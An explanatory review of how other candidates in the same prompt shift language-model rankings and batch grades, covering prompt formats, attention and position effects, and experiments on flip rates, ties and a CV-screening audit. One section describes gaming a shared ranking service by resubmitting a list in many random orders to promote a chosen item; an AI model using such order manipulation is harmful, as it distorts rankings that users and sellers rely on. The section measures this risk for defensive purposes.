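# How candidates in one prompt influence one another when language models rank or grade them

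## What happens when a model judges several items in one prompt?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge text as well as write it. Search systems use them to rank results by relevance, and researchers and online platforms use them to label posts or flag harmful comments. The builder of such a system must decide how many items to put in each prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Judging one item per prompt is simplest. Putting twenty or more in each prompt costs much less, but the model then processes them together, and its judgement of one item can depend on the others.

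*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a language model to grade 25 student answers to school science questions in one request. The prompt opens with a scale of 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a partially correct one and 2 for a correct one. After a line of context come 25 items labelled c0 to c24, each with a question, a reference answer and one student's answer. The prompt ends with a request for a JSON object, a machine-readable list that pairs each label with one digit. The model writes the 25 digits from left to right. The line of context includes the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own," but this instruction doesn't guarantee that the model grades them independently.

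### The formats

The 25 answers are the candidates, or items. *Batch grading* means asking for a separate verdict on each of many items in one prompt. The other common formats come from search. There, a fast method such as keyword matching fetches perhaps 100 documents, and a language model then reorders (reranks) them.

In *pointwise* ranking, the model judges one candidate per prompt. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues, 2025) reprints a typical prompt, which contains a passage and a search query and asks whether the passage answers the query, yes or no. The probability the model assigns to "yes" can serve as the passage's score. Other versions ask for a grade, for example from 0 to 3. A hundred passages take a hundred calls, which can run at the same time.

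*Pairwise* ranking puts two candidates into the prompt and asks the model which is more relevant. One way to turn the answers into a ranking is to count wins. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which a candidate earns one point for every rival it beats and half a point for every tie. Comparing all pairs among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, but a sorting algorithm can skip most of them, particularly if only the top few places matter.

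*Setwise* ranking shows the model a small set of candidates and asks only for the label of the best one. A sorting algorithm chooses the next set and assembles the ranking from the winners. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed about 123 calls on average to find the top ten of 100 passages with three passages per prompt.

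In *listwise* ranking, the model orders the whole list it is given. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, Sun and colleagues (2023) numbered the passages and had the model write an order such as [2] > [3] > [1]. This method was appealing partly because it needs only the model's text output. Earlier methods relied on the model's internal probabilities, which were not available for GPT-4 at the time.

Models sometimes return rankings with missing or repeated candidate numbers. The software package RankLLM (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes any extra text, keeps the first mention of a repeated number, and adds missing numbers at the end in their original order. A candidate that the model leaves out is therefore ranked partly by its position in the prompt, without any judgement of its content.

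| Format | Candidates in the prompt | What the model returns | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | Yes or no, or a grade | 100 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 2 | The better of the two | 4,950 |
| Setwise, sets of three | 3 | The best of the set | About 123 for the top ten |
| Listwise, windows of 20 | 20 | An order of all 20 | 9 |
| Batch grading, 25 at a time | 25 | A separate verdict on each | 4 |

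Researchers do not always use these names the same way. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They put 20 passages in each request, asked 20 separate questions about them, and called the method pointwise. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) call a similar set-up "batched pointwise scoring". Both methods count as batch grading here because the candidates share a prompt.

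### Why people put items together

The main reason to put several items in one prompt is to save money. Providers bill by the token, a word or piece of a word, and every request has to repeat the instructions. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed placing several inputs in one prompt to save tokens and time. If b items share a prompt, each bears 1/b of the instructions' cost (*Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, 2026). Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 50. An item then uses 1,050 input tokens on its own and 90 in a batch of 25. If each item takes 1,000 tokens, the saving is proportionally much smaller, from 2,000 to 1,040, because batching doesn't reduce the tokens in the items themselves.

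The savings from putting several items in one prompt can decide whether a large project goes ahead. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) consider a social scientist who wants to code 100,000 texts on four variables. Coding one text on one variable per prompt takes 400,000 calls. Coding 25 texts on all four variables per prompt takes 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80 percent.

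A shared prompt also saves time, since the model processes the query and the grading rules once per call instead of once per candidate. Some people also want the model to compare candidates, which it can't do when it sees only one passage at a time. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) describes listwise ranking as typically the most accurate format because it considers the candidates together, though how much comparison helps varies with the task.

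### Lists too long for one prompt

A hundred long documents may exceed a model's input limit, and even a list that fits may be too long for the model to handle well. The usual solution is a sliding window, which Sun and colleagues illustrate with eight passages, a window of four and a step of two. The model first orders the passages in positions 5 to 8. The window then moves up two positions, so the model compares the best two from the first group with the passages in positions 3 and 4. A third call covers positions 1 to 4. The passage that started last can reach first place in these three calls. But a passage ranked third in the first window stays at position 7, so its final place depends on which three other passages were in that window.

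By default, RankLLM reorders 100 candidates with a window of 20 and a step of 10. This takes nine calls, which must run one after another, and a single pass brings only the best ten to the front.

Other schemes reduce the waiting. In a tournament, the model ranks separate groups, and the best few from each go on to the next round. Another method has the model order a first batch, then adds one candidate from it, the pivot, to every other batch and drops any candidate that ranks below the pivot. Dedov's own method needs only one round. One version arranges 100 candidates in a ten-by-ten grid and treats every row and every column as a block. The model orders all 20 blocks in parallel. Each candidate appears in two blocks, which links the blocks and lets an algorithm such as PageRank combine the 20 orderings into a single list.

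Scores from separate prompts are easier to merge than rankings. Frohmann and colleagues split 100 candidates into five prompts of 20 and sort them all by score, which assumes that a 0.7 means the same in every prompt. With a long context window, the candidates sometimes don't need to be split. Li and colleagues put all 100 passages into the first prompt, ask for the best and the worst, remove both, and repeat with the rest, which gives a complete ranking in 50 calls.

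### Separability, and three ways to break it

A teacher who grades 25 answers in one request, and then uses the grades as if each answer had had a request to itself, relies on an assumption that Xie and Alanwar call *separability*: the verdict on an item is the same in every context. They divide the context into three parts:

- the *slot*, which is the item's position in the prompt;
- the *neighbour order*, which is the order in which the other items appear;
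- the *membership*, which is the set of other items in the prompt, whatever their order.

Let Yᵢ(c) be the verdict on item i in context c. Separability requires Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item i and any two contexts c and c′. Ordinary language models have no mechanism that enforces this. When a model writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has already processed the other 24 items and its first eleven verdicts.

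A ranking cannot be separable in this strict sense, because a candidate's rank by definition depends on the other candidates. The nearest equivalent is that whether A ranks above B should not depend on their positions in the prompt or on whether the prompt also includes C.

An example with four student answers is enough to show the three parts separately. Suppose the prompt contains answers from Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, in that order, and we are examining the verdict on Ben's answer.

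| Change | Order in the prompt | What is different for Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ana, **Ben**, Chloe, Dev | |
| Slot only | Ana, Chloe, Dev, **Ben** | It moves from second to fourth; the others keep their order |
| Neighbour order only | Dev, **Ben**, Ana, Chloe | It stays second; the same three others appear in a new order |
| Membership only | Ana, **Ben**, Chloe, Eli | It stays second; Eli's answer takes the place of Dev's |

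Ben's answer is identical in all four prompts, so a separable grader would give it the same grade each time. In practice, the three changes tend to occur together. Shuffling a whole batch usually changes both an item's slot and the order of its neighbours, and randomly assigning the items to new batches changes all three.

Xie and Alanwar give a real example of such a mixture. A science question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer was that the optimum lies within the range. One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grade was CORRECT. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, also graded the answer CORRECT when it was the only one in the prompt, with a probability of 0.97. In random batch A, the answer was item 14 of 25, and the model graded it PARTIAL with a probability that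 rounds to 1.00. In batch B it was item 15, and the grade was PARTIAL again, at 0.85. In batch C it was item 8, and the grade was CORRECT, at 1.00.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the answer was a borderline case whose verdict any small edit would change. They made two edits that should not matter, renaming the item labels and rewording the instruction, and batch A still produced PARTIAL after each. When the answer was judged by itself, it was still marked CORRECT after its label was renamed. So the verdict changed with the batch but not with these edits. We can't tell from this example which part of the context was responsible, because batches A, B and C differ in slot, neighbour order and membership all at once. A teacher who looked at the model's confidence would have found little reason to doubt any of the four verdicts.

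### Ranking quality and decisions

Studies of these effects measure two kinds of outcome. For rankings, the standard measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. To calculate it, one takes the relevance grade that human assessors gave the document at rank i and divides it by log₂(i + 1), so that documents further down count for less. One then adds up the results for the first ten ranks and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. If a query has just two relevant documents, both with grade 1, and the model places them first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.92.

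Often, though, each verdict leads to an action, such as passing a student, removing a comment or sending a document to a reviewer. The natural measure is then the *flip rate*, the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions, such as two random batches. If 30 of 200 comments are above the removal threshold in one condition and below it in the other, the flip rate is 15 percent. Which changes count as flips depends on the threshold. Xie and Alanwar set it between CORRECT and all other grades, so the student's answer above flips between batches A and C, but a change from PARTIAL to INCORRECT would not count.

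The flip rate can change while nDCG@10 stays the same. Frohmann and colleagues point out that nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the top ten, whereas a threshold applies to the absolute value of each score. If the scores of two documents drop from 0.55 and 0.52 to 0.49 and 0.46, their order is unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 that accepted both documents now rejects them.

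## How does one item reach another item's score inside the model?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that attention is the only component of a transformer that lets tokens exchange information. So if Ana's answer affects Ben's grade, the influence has to pass through attention.

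### Reading from left to right

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a token receives a weighted average of information from the tokens before it and from itself. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE³RANK*, give the usual formula for the weight that token t places on token j:

A(t, j) = softmax(Qₜ · Kⱼ / √d), taken over all positions j ≤ t

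The model computes a "query" vector Qₜ from token t and a "key" vector Kⱼ from each token j. Their dot product is large when the two match well. The *causal mask* gives tokens after position t a weight of zero, and the softmax function turns the remaining products into positive weights that add up to 1.

Because of the mask, information flows only forward. When the model processes Chloe's answer, it can draw on Ana's and Ben's answers before it, but the vectors for Ana's answer are the same whatever comes later. Ana's answer can also influence Chloe's indirectly, when tokens in Ben's answer take in information from Ana's in one layer and tokens in Chloe's take in the result in the next. And since the attention weights add up to 1, an irrelevant item can affect the score just by taking weight away from the item the model is judging.

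Whether a later item can affect an earlier one depends on where the model produces the score. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, study models that rank products for recommendation and score each candidate by the average log-probability of its own tokens. With an ordinary model, this score has the form

sᵢ = f(H, cᵢ, c<ᵢ, pᵢ)

where H is the shared context, cᵢ the candidate, c<ᵢ the candidates before it and pᵢ its position. Later candidates don't appear in the formula. If the four students' answers were products scored this way, Dev's could not affect Ben's.

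In batch grading, the model writes the grades after all the answers, so the token for Ben's grade can draw on Chloe's and Dev's answers as well as Ana's. Chloe's and Dev's answers could not change how the model processed Ben's answer, because they come after it. Attention-based rerankers deliberately use the fact that later tokens can draw on everything before them. *HeadRank* (2026) places the search query after the documents so that the query's tokens can draw on all of them.

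In *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) found that their ranker did noticeably worse when the query came only at the end of the prompt and not also in the instructions at the start. They suggest that an early query lets the model process each document with the query already in context. The same mechanism also lets one candidate affect how the model processes the next.

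### What changes when an item moves

Attention also needs to account for word order, so most models add a position encoding. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Another kind, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

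If Ben's answer moves from second to fourth in the prompt, it is farther from the instructions and closer to where the model writes the grade. This shift alone can change the attention weights, even if the model ignores the other answers.

Bito and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to rank 25 films for a user. One change blocked attention between films. Another gave every film the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the shared context. They then shuffled the films and measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair.

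| Version of the model | Agreement across orders (τ) | Ranking quality (nDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention and positions | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| No attention between films | 0.919 | 0.730 |
| Same position numbers for every film | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| Both changes | 0.988 | 0.726 |

Bito and colleagues' experiment shows that attention between candidates and differences in their positions both contribute to order dependence in this model, but it doesn't establish which matters more. They conclude that attention is the main cause, yet blocking it raised τ by only 0.03 compared with the ordinary model, and equalising the positions as well added another 0.07. The version with equal positions alone was unstable, but it also ranked badly, perhaps because films with the same position numbers are hard to tell apart when the model can still attend to all of them.

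### Why the start and end of a prompt may count for more

Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less than information at the beginning or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Several recent papers derive a similar tendency from the models' architecture.

In a simple example, a prompt has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The table shows how much of the third token's final vector comes from each of the three.

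| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

With two layers, the first token gains because it contributes both directly and through the second token. Wu and colleagues prove that in a model made only of attention layers, under some technical conditions, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for evenly spread attention in long prompts. With H layers, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, is

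(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

For one layer, this equals 1 at every position in the prompt. For two layers, it is about 4.6 one percent of the way in, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0 at the end.

Real models don't concentrate all influence on the first token, partly because each layer adds its result to the old vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection). *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer as a mixture, (1 − λ)I + λA, where I leaves every token as it was, A is the attention step and λ is the weight on attention. The last row of the table uses λ = ½, and the middle token now has the smallest share of influence.

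In one theory, the causal mask favours early tokens, while residual connections and position encodings that give more weight to nearby text favour late ones. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average gap between the theory's predictions and the measured influence of input tokens was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory. The gap reflects how much influence would have to be moved, and how far, to make the two match. An earlier paper, *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), compared ordinary runs with runs that blocked attention between documents. It also found that causal attention generally favours distant content, while RoPE, a position encoding, favours nearby content.

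It is less clear how far this explains the behaviour of actual models. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls the advantage of early tokens a "structural certainty", but *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) states that causal masking and residual connections have not been shown to produce the pattern in every case, since effects from different layers and inputs can cancel. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave out training and the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. All these theories concern how much influence a position has, so they don't predict whether a particular neighbour will raise or lower a grade.

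Training may also contribute to positional bias. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that relevant passages tend to come early in the lists commonly used to train rerankers, and suggest that models therefore learn to favour early passages. When they balanced the positions in the training data and adjusted the training objective, their model did about equally well wherever the relevant passage stood. So training can counteract the bias, but we can't tell from this how much of the bias training caused.

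### How much do candidates attend to one another?

The architecture lets each candidate's tokens attend to all earlier candidates, but in a trained model they may do so only a little. Gupta and colleagues looked at the attention weights of Mistral-7B, an open model they had trained to pick relevant passages from a list. In the middle layers, most tokens in a passage attended to their own passage, to the instructions, or to one or two other passages. Certain tokens near the end of the prompt, such as the colon before the answer, attended mainly to the relevant passage.

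Gupta and colleagues then trained a version in which passages could not attend to one another and all had the same position numbers. With the same training objective and 50 passages per prompt, this version put a relevant passage first for 28.4 percent of queries, against 28.7 percent for the ordinary one. Attention between passages evidently added little to accuracy on this task. But the test doesn't show that the two versions chose the same passage for each query. The passages also still competed for selection, because the final tokens could draw on all of them.

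The comparison at the end of the prompt may depend on a small part of the model. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. Yan and colleagues use only two of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B to score each candidate by the attention it receives from text after the candidates. After training, this method ranked passages better on average than the 11 other rerankers they tested.

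Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, found some evidence that a few attention heads, which they call "interference heads", let text in one item affect answers to others. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes, and tested only a small set of examples.

This kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a map of attention weights, because a token can place a large weight on another without that weight affecting the answer. Researchers disagree about how reliably these weights explain a model's output, as Chen, Gutiérrez and Su (2024) note in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*.

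### Texts and earlier verdicts

Since the model writes its verdicts from left to right, each can depend on those before it. Xie and Alanwar express this as

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)

In the formula, x stands for all the item texts, yₜ for the verdict on the item in slot t, and y<ₜ for the verdicts already written. The probability of the whole list of verdicts is the product of each verdict's probability given all the texts and the earlier verdicts.

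For the four students, the factor for Ben's grade is p(y_Ben | x, y_Ana). The other three students' answers are part of x, and their influence on Ben's grade is the *text channel*. The factor also conditions on Ana's grade, whose influence is the *verdict channel*. It doesn't include Chloe's and Dev's grades because the model hasn't written them yet. The answers also affect Ana's grade, so the two channels are connected.

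Sharing a prompt can change decisions even when the model has no earlier verdicts to draw on. Xie and Alanwar also tested the commercial model Jev, which answers a separate question about each item instead of writing a list. On two sets of Chinese comments, judging 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2 and 10.7 percent of decisions. Repeating the same batches changed only 1.7 and 1.5 percent.

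In a written list, no other item's text or verdict precedes the first item's own. Xie and Alanwar tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, keeping items in their slots and reordering most of their neighbours. In the first slot, 4.0 percent of decisions changed, compared with 9.9 to 11.8 percent in the four other slots they examined. This fits the account above, but it doesn't show whether the influence comes through earlier texts or earlier verdicts, because the first item has neither before it.

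### Editing the model's answer partway through

To separate the channels, Xie and Alanwar edited the prompt and the model's unfinished answer. They used the same five models and two tasks: grading student answers and rating the harmfulness of social-media comments from 0 to 4. The threshold for grading was again CORRECT, and for comments it was 2 or higher.

They chose 200 target items per task and placed each among 24 random neighbours, once in the thirteenth slot and once in the last. The model wrote its verdicts as usual. They then cut off the answer just before the target's digit, made an edit, and read the probability the model assigned to each possible digit. They took replacement texts and verdicts from a second set of 24 neighbours, which the model had also graded with the target. The target's text and slot stayed the same.

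As a check, they cut off the answer without editing anything, which reproduced the original verdict in 97.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. They measured the effect of each edit against this unedited version. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the ten combinations of model and task.

| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from the other batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from the other batch | 9–26% |
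| Both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those each neighbour gets alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts raised by one level where possible | 5–33% |
| Each neighbour's text replaced with a dash | 12–41% |
| Target's verdict written first | 6–22% |

Changing only the verdicts or only the texts changed decisions in every model, so each channel has a causal effect. The size of the effect varies widely. In Granite, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, lowering the earlier verdicts changed 54 percent of decisions on student answers but only 8 percent on comments.

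Shuffling the earlier grades leaves the number of each grade unchanged, so the model must respond to more than their overall mix. It may respond to which neighbour received which grade, or simply to which grades came last. Shuffling can't distinguish these. Replacing the neighbours' verdicts with the ones they get when judged alone had a smaller effect. Xie and Alanwar suggest that part of the batch's influence may come through the errors or shifts it causes in the neighbours' verdicts. But the replacement verdicts also fit the neighbours' texts, which may make them less disruptive than shuffled ones.

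Some of the more extreme edits suggest that earlier verdicts matter mainly when their texts are also present. When Qwen3-8B graded comments, setting all earlier verdicts to the lowest level changed 69 percent of decisions. Also replacing each neighbour's text with a dash reduced this to 10 percent, close to the 12 percent from removing the texts alone. The model may use the graded neighbours as examples of how to apply the scale, which it can't do when a grade has no text. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and a model would rarely write such a uniform list of verdicts itself.

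### Why the two channels do not add up

If texts and verdicts contributed separately, swapping both should change as many decisions as the two single swaps combined. In all ten combinations, swapping both changed fewer decisions than that, and in seven it changed fewer than either swap alone.

Counts of decisions can hide changes that cancel out, so Xie and Alanwar also compared probabilities. Suppose the target has a 0.90 probability of being judged CORRECT in batch A. Swapping in only the texts from batch B lowers it to 0.70, and swapping in only the verdicts lowers it to 0.80. If the effects added up, swapping both would lower it to 0.60. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and this prediction. If the four contexts were unrelated, the average squared interaction would be twice the average squared effect of a single swap. The measured ratio was close to two in nine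 of the ten combinations, so changing either the texts or the verdicts was almost like drawing a new batch.

One might object that probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so effects that add up on some underlying scale could look as if they don't. Xie and Alanwar tested this too. On any such scale, new texts would have to push the probability in the same direction whichever verdicts accompanied them. These made-up values break that rule:

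| | Verdicts from A | Verdicts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from A | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Texts from B | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Replacing A's texts with B's lowers the probability when the verdicts are A's and raises it when they are B's. Xie and Alanwar found such crossings, with gaps of more than 0.2, in 349 of 3,991 cases. They estimate that numerical error could explain about 60 of them, or 115 on a pessimistic assumption. In 95 percent of the crossings, the mismatched combinations gave probabilities closer to 0.5, so the model was less certain when the verdicts did not belong to the texts. A single swap therefore measures both the influence of the new material and the disturbance from a mismatch that would not occur in an ordinary batch.

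## How much does the result change when the same items are reordered?

The simplest test of order dependence is to shuffle the candidates, rerun the model with the same query and compare the results. Any difference comes from the order, apart from the small amount of noise that some systems show even on identical input.

### An index of instability

To compare rankings, Frohmann and colleagues use an index called τ-PSI, which they adapted from earlier work on position sensitivity. They have a model score the same candidates in ten random orders, sort the candidates by score each time, and calculate Kendall's τ for every pair of the ten rankings. The index is

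τ-PSI = (1 − mean pairwise τ) / 2

Suppose three runs over candidates A, B and C return the rankings ABC, ABC and BAC. The first two are identical, so their τ is 1. BAC agrees with each of them on two of the three pairs of candidates and reverses the third, so τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 for both comparisons. The mean of the three τ values is 5/9, and the index is (1 − 5/9)/2, or about 0.22.

If there are no ties, the index is the average share of candidate pairs that two runs put in opposite orders. It is 0 when every run returns the same ranking and 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated.

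For Qwen3-4B without further training, the index averaged 0.298 across 18 collections of search queries, so the rankings from two shuffles differed on roughly 30 percent of document pairs. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent only up to 4 billion parameters. The index was 0.394 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and between 0.27 and 0.30 for all the models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

This result reflects more than order, because each query's 100 documents were split into five prompts of 20, and shuffling also changed which documents shared a prompt. Question answering, where the index was 0.224, is a cleaner test of order because its ten passages fit into a single prompt.

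Only a few of the ten passages are relevant to each question, and the index counts every swap among the irrelevant ones. The index can therefore be high even though nDCG@10 on the same task is 0.911, and the swaps may make little difference to anyone who uses the ranking. It helps to look at the decisions that follow from the ranking.

### Equal quality, different decisions

Frohmann and colleagues measured three such decisions. The first is which documents a score threshold retains. They tuned a threshold for each collection on half of its queries, then applied it unchanged to the other half in all ten orders. They measured the overlap between two retained sets as the number of documents in both divided by the number in at least one. If the threshold retains ten documents in each of two orders, and eight are the same, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

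They then trained Qwen3-4B in five different ways. The five versions scored nearly the same on the usual measure, nDCG@10, at 0.449 to 0.459. They differed more in how much their retained sets overlapped when the order changed, from 0.66 to 0.84. For sets of ten documents, that range runs from about two documents replaced per reordering to about one. The untrained model's overlap was 0.44, or about four of ten replaced.

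| Model | nDCG@10 on search | Overlap of retained sets | Answers that change | Training pairs that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.370 | 0.44 | 22% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, five trained versions | 0.449–0.459 | 0.66–0.84 | 13–18% | 66–87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.468 | 0.71 | 9% | 49% |

Little of the change from reordering is due to noise. When the most stable trained version scored the same documents twice in the same order, the retained sets overlapped by 0.985. Reordering mainly affects documents near the threshold, which are less likely to be relevant. About 22 percent of the documents that moved in or out were relevant, compared with 44 percent of those retained under both orders.

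For the second decision, another language model answered a question using the five highest-scoring passages. With the untrained scorer, two orders of the same passages led to different answers 22 percent of the time. Some of these differences may arise because the answering model is itself sensitive to the order of its five passages.

The third decision is which responses to use as training data. Developers often train a model on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Here the pair was the scorer's highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. Reordering the responses changed the pair 88 percent of the time overall, and 92 and 93 percent of the time on the two collections with eight responses per prompt. Eight responses allow 56 chosen-rejected pairs, so picking at random would give a different pair 98 percent of the time.

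Reordering can change the pair of responses without making it worse, since several responses may be equally good. But on four datasets with clear right answers, reordering changed whether the untrained model's top response was correct for 65 percent of the prompts, so the order often determined whether a training label was correct.

A deployed system normally receives its candidates in a fixed order, usually that of the search engine. This makes the output repeatable, but a different order might produce a better result.

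### GPT-5.4 and the problem of ties

Frohmann and colleagues tested a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI. It looks fairly stable in the table, but they warn that its results depend on how ties are treated. The model gave both candidates the same score in nearly half of all pairs, so their order has to be decided some other way.

They broke ties by document ID, which stays the same when the list is shuffled. Under that rule, reordering changed 9 percent of answers and 49 percent of training pairs. Sorting software often leaves tied items in their input order, and with that rule the figures rose to 20 and 85 percent. Much of the apparent stability therefore came from the tie-break, and a developer who sorts the scores in the usual way would see the higher figures.

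For the same reason, they leave GPT-5.4 out of their τ-PSI comparison. Its grades also vary slightly even when the order stays the same. In a check on three queries, two runs over the same list agreed on 96 percent of the grades. Some of the change in its retained sets is therefore noise, though three queries are too few to estimate how much.

### How an item's rank varies with its slot

Shuffling the whole list moves every item at once. To measure the effect of a single position, one can instead move one item through the list and keep the others in the same relative order. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) did this in *Ranked by Position* with Llama 3.2 3B, which they had trained to rank 25 films for a user. They took a film with no record of the user later rating it, put it in each of the 25 positions in turn, and averaged the rank the model gave it over many lists.

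The film ranked highest when it was placed between the start and the middle of the input list, and lower when it was placed first or near the end. Its rank in the output differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst slots. The gap was 6.62 places for books and 4.12 for fashion products. A version of the model built to ignore order showed a gap of only 0.06 places in every domain, so the averaging did not create this pattern.

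Moving the film to a favourable slot in the list of 25 raised it by 1.86 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.33. A more skilful edit to the description might have a larger effect, so this comparison shows only that position has a fairly strong effect.

### What control over the order is worth

If the order of the candidates affects their ranking, someone who controls the order can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues consider a shared ranking service where a client submits a list of candidates and wants one of them to rank well. The client can't change any candidate's content, but it can submit the list in up to 50 random orders and keep the one that ranks its candidate highest.

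The measure promo@5 is the share of items that rank outside the top five on average but reach it in at least one of the orders tried. For example, a film that ranks ninth on average over 50 orders but fourth in one of them would count as a success. A film with an average rank of third wouldn't count, because it is already in the top five on average.

On films, promo@5 was 0.12. Another 15 percent of the target films already ranked in the top five on average. Trying more random orders raised promo@5, but with diminishing returns. It was 0.02 with one order, 0.07 with five, 0.09 with ten and 0.10 with 20. A client who tries only five orders gets more than half of the benefit of trying 50.

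| Model | Films | Books | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The table gives promo@5 with 50 orderings. It shows no clear trend with model size, and retraining the same film model with a different random seed changed the result about as much as switching to another model. The result varied far more with the kind of product. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on position when the content provides little information, as in the book and fashion data, where purchase records are sparse. The pattern fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

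The 0.57 for books needs some care because the promoted items were books for which the data contain no later rating by that user, and the user might have liked some of them. The attack also requires control over the whole list and repeated access to the output, which the seller of a single book would rarely have. But random search is crude, and a client who knew which slots the model favours could probably do better.

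A developer can estimate this risk without running the attack, by measuring how well the rankings from ordinary shuffles agree. Across eight models and three domains, promo@5 was higher where this agreement, measured by Kendall's τ, was lower (correlation −0.97). Some of this correlation is inevitable, because an item can only be promoted if its rank changes. The correlation also comes largely from differences between domains. For the eight models in the film domain alone, it was −0.54, which can't be distinguished from chance with only eight points.

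### Four CVs in every possible order

With a short list, researchers can test every order instead of a sample. In a November 2026 hiring audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave models four CVs and asked which candidate should go on to the next round. Four CVs have 24 possible orders, and the strongest CV occupies each slot in six of them, once with every arrangement of the other three. The effect of the other CVs' order therefore averages out, and only the strongest CV's slot differs.

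The CVs were synthetic. For each of 14 jobs, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline CV with all the required qualifications. The researchers then made variants by removing up to three of these or adding up to three preferred qualifications, so they knew which CV should win. Fifteen experts in the relevant professions agreed with the intended order 81 percent of the time on average.

The audit used four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They are much larger than most models in this literature. The strongest CV won more often than any other, but it did best when listed last and won less often the closer it was to the top of the list.

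With pairs of CVs, too, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, by 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Because the models could also declare a tie, this doesn't fully support Roy and colleagues' inference that the weaker CV was then more likely to win.

A recruiter who used these models and listed applicants by date of application would give late applicants an edge. The size of that edge is harder to estimate for real CVs, because the test CVs were variants of the same document that differed in a few lines, making them more closely matched than those on most real shortlists.

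### Order mostly decides close contests

A model that strongly prefers one candidate will usually pick it in any position, so reordering matters more when the candidates are close. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tests this on models that, like Jev, choose among given options without writing text. The models answered each question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. A model also judged each option alone, which showed how certain it was without any effect from order.

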